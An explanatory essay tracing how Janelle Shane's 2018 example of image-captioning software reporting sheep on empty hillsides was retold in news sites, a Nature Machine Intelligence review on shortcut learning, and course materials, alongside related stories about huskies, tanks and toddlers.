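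Zhang and colleagues then had the Qwen model propose improvements based on its own mistakes. Two passed their tests, a more detailed view of the picture and a counting procedure, and they built both into the model's weights. The detailed view alone raised the model's score to 78.4%, and adding the counting procedure raised it to 91.1%. Most of the errors that remained with the detailed view had evidently come from how the model counted rather than from a lack of visual detail, at least on this benchmark, which had also supplied some of the model's practice questions.

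## How the sheep example spread through press, research and teaching

Four websites shared Shane's post within four days. On 3 March 2018, the economist Brad DeLong recommended it in *Should-Read* (2018) on the website of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization. Lexica linked to it on MetaFilter the same day. The technology news site Slashdot summarized it on 5 March in *Do Neural Nets Dream of Electric Sheep?*, and the science magazine Nautilus reprinted it on 6 March. All four used Shane's own words and differ mainly in what they left out.

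| Retelling | Sheep in empty fields | Animals in odd places | Systems named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong | Cut | Kept in part | Azure, but only for giraffes |
| Lexica | Cut | Kept in part | None |
| Slashdot | Kept | Kept in part | Azure |
| Nautilus | Kept | Kept | Azure and NeuralTalk2 |

DeLong kept Shane's remark that neural networks "can find sheep easily in fields and mountainsides" but cut the three landscapes where Azure had wrongly detected sheep. Anyone who read only this extract would have thought the software worked well only in fields.

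Slashdot's summary included the empty fields and Shane's question "What's going on here?", but not her answer about the training pictures. One commenter thought Azure had mistaken tubes sticking out of the ground for legs and white rocks in a creek bed for wool. Another pointed out that closely cropped grass is itself a sign of sheep.

Nautilus changed little except the title, which became "This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep". The singular "Net" fits the empty fields, which Shane tested only on Azure, but not the rest of the article, where most of the captions came from NeuralTalk2.

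The claim about neural networks in general came from Shane herself, on AI Weirdness, but she also named both programs, so a careful reader could see how narrow her evidence was. Three of the four retellings left out that information. On MetaFilter, where the extract named no system, one commenter warned that self-driving cars use the same technology and so would make the same kind of errors. Captions of single photographs are weak evidence for that, since a car's software has different training data and a continuous view of the road.

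Dan Q discussed the post on his blog, danq.me. He named Azure but wrote about both experiments as if they had tested a single AI. He also wrote that a sheep up a tree becomes a bird, but Shane's climbing animals were goats.

### Shane's book and interviews

Shane's book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) explains how AI works and what people can expect from it, according to Scientific American. She discussed the book on an American radio program in November 2019, and the sheep appear in the introduction to Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019). The producers wrote that you can think you are training a network to recognize sheep when "it's just learning what a green grassy hill looks like". Their next example was a network that learned to associate tumors with the rulers beside them.

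This version leaves out Azure and the captions. It also describes a network trained specifically to find sheep, whereas Azure's service covered thousands of words. It goes further than Shane's results, because a network that had learned only about hills would have had no reason to call an indoor sheep a cat. In the interview itself, Shane talked about pickup lines, recipes and an Uber car that had killed a pedestrian, but did not mention the sheep.

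By October 2020, the false giraffes had become better known than the false sheep. In *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, an interview in the fiction magazine Penumbric, Shane called them "a bit of a running joke in machine learning". She had attributed them to Azure in 2018, but now attributed them to "image recognition algorithms", which seemed to report giraffes when they had no good answer. She again gave no count.

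By then the joke also drew on a test by OpenAI. The company had nudged a robot hand with a toy giraffe while the hand held a Rubik's Cube, and called this the "Plush Giraffe Perturbation Test". Shane jokingly proposed that every machine learning paper should include one.

### The hillside in a research review

Geirhos and colleagues used the half of the post that DeLong and Lexica had left out. The opening figure of their 2020 review of shortcuts shows one of Shane's green hillsides with the note "Describes green hillside as grazing sheep". The same figure includes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan. The detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and much worse on X-rays from new ones.

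The review later discusses the sheep alongside the cow on a beach from Beery and colleagues' study. The two errors are opposites, since a network can miss an animal against an unfamiliar background and report one that isn't there when the background is familiar. The review cites a controlled experiment for the first error and a blog post for the second.

They also left out the product's name, writing that a landscape without animals "might be labelled" as grazing sheep by a "DNN" (deep neural network). Readers have to follow the citation to learn that this was one company's captioning service. Their argument doesn't depend on that service, though, because they cite seven other works for the claim that many models base their predictions on context.

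The review appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which brought the hillside example to scientific readers, but people summarizing the review tended to leave out the sheep. Three of the review's authors began *Shortcuts*, an article for general readers in The Gradient, with four pigeons that had learned to diagnose breast cancer, and never mentioned sheep in the text. *When Models Take Shortcuts*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses cows in pastures instead.

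Citations of Shane's post in other research papers are hard to find. The similar title of a paper by Mickus and colleagues is not evidence of influence, because both titles play on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*. The paper's dataset is called SHEEP, but it contains 20,000 texts for testing software that detects hallucinations. People wrote 400 of the texts with deliberate mistakes, then checked 1,200 machine translations of them and corrected these where necessary. These texts were meant to remain a useful test after the models that produced the rest of the dataset became outdated.

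### The sheep in class

Course materials that use the sheep example are also rare. The clearest case is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of lecture slides from University College Cork (Bridge, 2026). Derek Bridge lists "grassy background correlated with sheep" in a table of shortcuts, without naming Shane. The other entries are huskies on snow, horses in pictures printed with the photographer's details, tanks in different weather, and equipment visible in chest X-rays.

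Bridge warns in a heading that some of the examples "may be urban myths" but doesn't say which. The sheep example is not a myth, since Shane published the pictures and named the service. But Bridge describes the task as identifying an animal's species, which makes the error look more excusable than it was. A program that must name a species for every picture has to name one even for an empty hillside, whereas Azure could have described only the grass.

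The example suits teaching because students can see for themselves that the field is empty and can guess the faulty rule without knowing any mathematics. It also illustrates Bridge's distinction between two sources of spurious correlations. Some come from how people gathered the data, such as the rulers in photographs of skin lesions, and others come from the world, such as sheep living on grass.

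When Science Friday's host, Ira Flatow, brought up the saying "garbage in, garbage out", Shane agreed that it still applied. It doesn't quite fit the sheep example, because the training photographs could all have been genuine and correctly labeled, and even a fair sample of the world's sheep would show most of them on grass.

The example can also lead students to think that the cause was established, when Shane only inferred it from Azure's output. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), an article for children, has a better demonstration. It reports that an image description website correctly named a horse photographed on grass and a camel photographed in a desert. Given two pictures of a horse and a camel side by side, the website described the pair in the desert as two camels and the pair in a greener enclosure as two horses. The animals were the same both times, so the difference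 must have come from the rest of the picture.

The article also cites a 2022 study in which image recognition tools were right more than 80% of the time on ordinary pictures but only 35% of the time when the object had a different background. Teachers need figures like these to show how large the effect can be, because the sheep example doesn't provide them.

Both sources suggest training networks on pictures of animals against random backgrounds as a remedy. The children's article adds that this blocks only the shortcuts engineers have thought of. For example, a network that can no longer use the grass might use the lighting.

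### Huskies and tanks

An older example makes the same point as the sheep. Carpentries Incubator's *Problems with AI*, a draft lesson for biomedical researchers, describes a network that correctly told wolves from huskies in eight pictures out of ten. The lesson shows a husky that the network labeled a wolf and highlights the pixels that influenced the decision, which were all in the snow.

This is stronger evidence than Shane had, because nobody had checked which parts of her landscapes led Azure to report sheep. However, the lesson doesn't mention that in 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained the classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, to find out whether people would notice the problem. Their example shows that a network can learn the background when researchers arrange the pictures that way, whereas Shane found her errors in a commercial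 service that nobody had designed to fail.

In the tank story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks, and it works perfectly until someone realizes that it has learned to recognize the weather instead. The details vary between tellings. A Slashdot commenter had heard that the network was supposed to tell American tanks from Soviet ones and had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, "or vice versa". Another commenter told the story about airplanes. A MetaFilter user remembered reading in the 1980s about aerial photographs in which "tank spotted" meant a forest under an overcast sky. In *Machine Learning, Bias, and Hype* (2020), slides for an introductory course at the University of Washington, Noah Smith writes that the network learned to tell clear pictures from blurry ones, and he lists this as fact beside documented cases.

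Another MetaFilter user linked to a collection of sources that concluded the story was an urban legend, though this user would not have been surprised if some version had happened. The user who had told the aerial version then conceded that they had probably heard it from colleagues, who may have known it was apocryphal. Geirhos and colleagues call it the "tank legend". On Slashdot, someone half remembered another story, about an AI that suffocated train passengers because it had learned to run the ventilation by watching a clock. That story turned out to be from Peter Watts's novel *Starfish*.

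A teacher can make the same point with any of these stories, true or not. But students who ask how often such failures happen, or how anyone found the cause, won't find answers in the tank story. The sheep example at least has a date, a named product and a witness.

### Don't toddlers do this too?

Dan Q, who had children aged four and one, found the mistakes rather human and compared the captions with how small children learn language. A toddler who has seen mostly suburbs may call the first cow they see a dog. His youngest had just waved goodbye to an empty room, presumably because the child often left that room on the way to bed. Dan Q thought such similarities were perhaps the most accessible evidence that neural networks are a strong, if imperfect, model of how brains work.

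The cow is not a very good parallel, because a child who has never seen one may have no word for it and use the closest word they know, whereas Azure already had "sheep" in its vocabulary. The wave is much closer to what happened in the fields, since a familiar setting was enough to produce the usual response even though nobody was there.

Geirhos and colleagues' review supports part of Dan Q's point, though it was not a reply to him. People react faster to objects in the settings where they expect them, so human vision uses context too. But citing four studies, Geirhos and colleagues write that people's answers suffer much less than a network's when the usual context is missing. A person might take slightly longer to recognize a sheep in a kitchen, but would still identify it correctly.

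They also argue that similar behavior doesn't show that two systems work in the same way. In their example, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colors apart, which was surprising because rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint. This story is only slightly better sourced than the one about the tanks. A colleague told it to one of the researchers in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. Still, it shows why making the same mistake, or succeeding at the same task, is poor evidence that two systems use the same method.

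Commenters gave examples of how people make similar mistakes. One MetaFilter user had mistaken furniture sticking out of a dumpster for a man leaning against a wall, and realized the error on getting closer. A Slashdot commenter thought that a person far from a field might take posts for sheep until none had moved for an hour. People can often correct themselves by taking another look, which a system with one photograph can't do. But this doesn't fully explain why people do better, because Lin and colleagues found that people also far outperformed the models on still pictures of unusual scenes.

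Children also seem to need far fewer examples. University of British Columbia's *What do we learn?* (2024), a lecture for an advanced course, asks whether being "surrounded by green" is part of the definition of a cow, and whether a network needs to see cows in different environments. It adds, without giving a source, "Kids don't need this." Dan Q's toddler, who had just come from the suburbs, might still have needed to see at least one cow.
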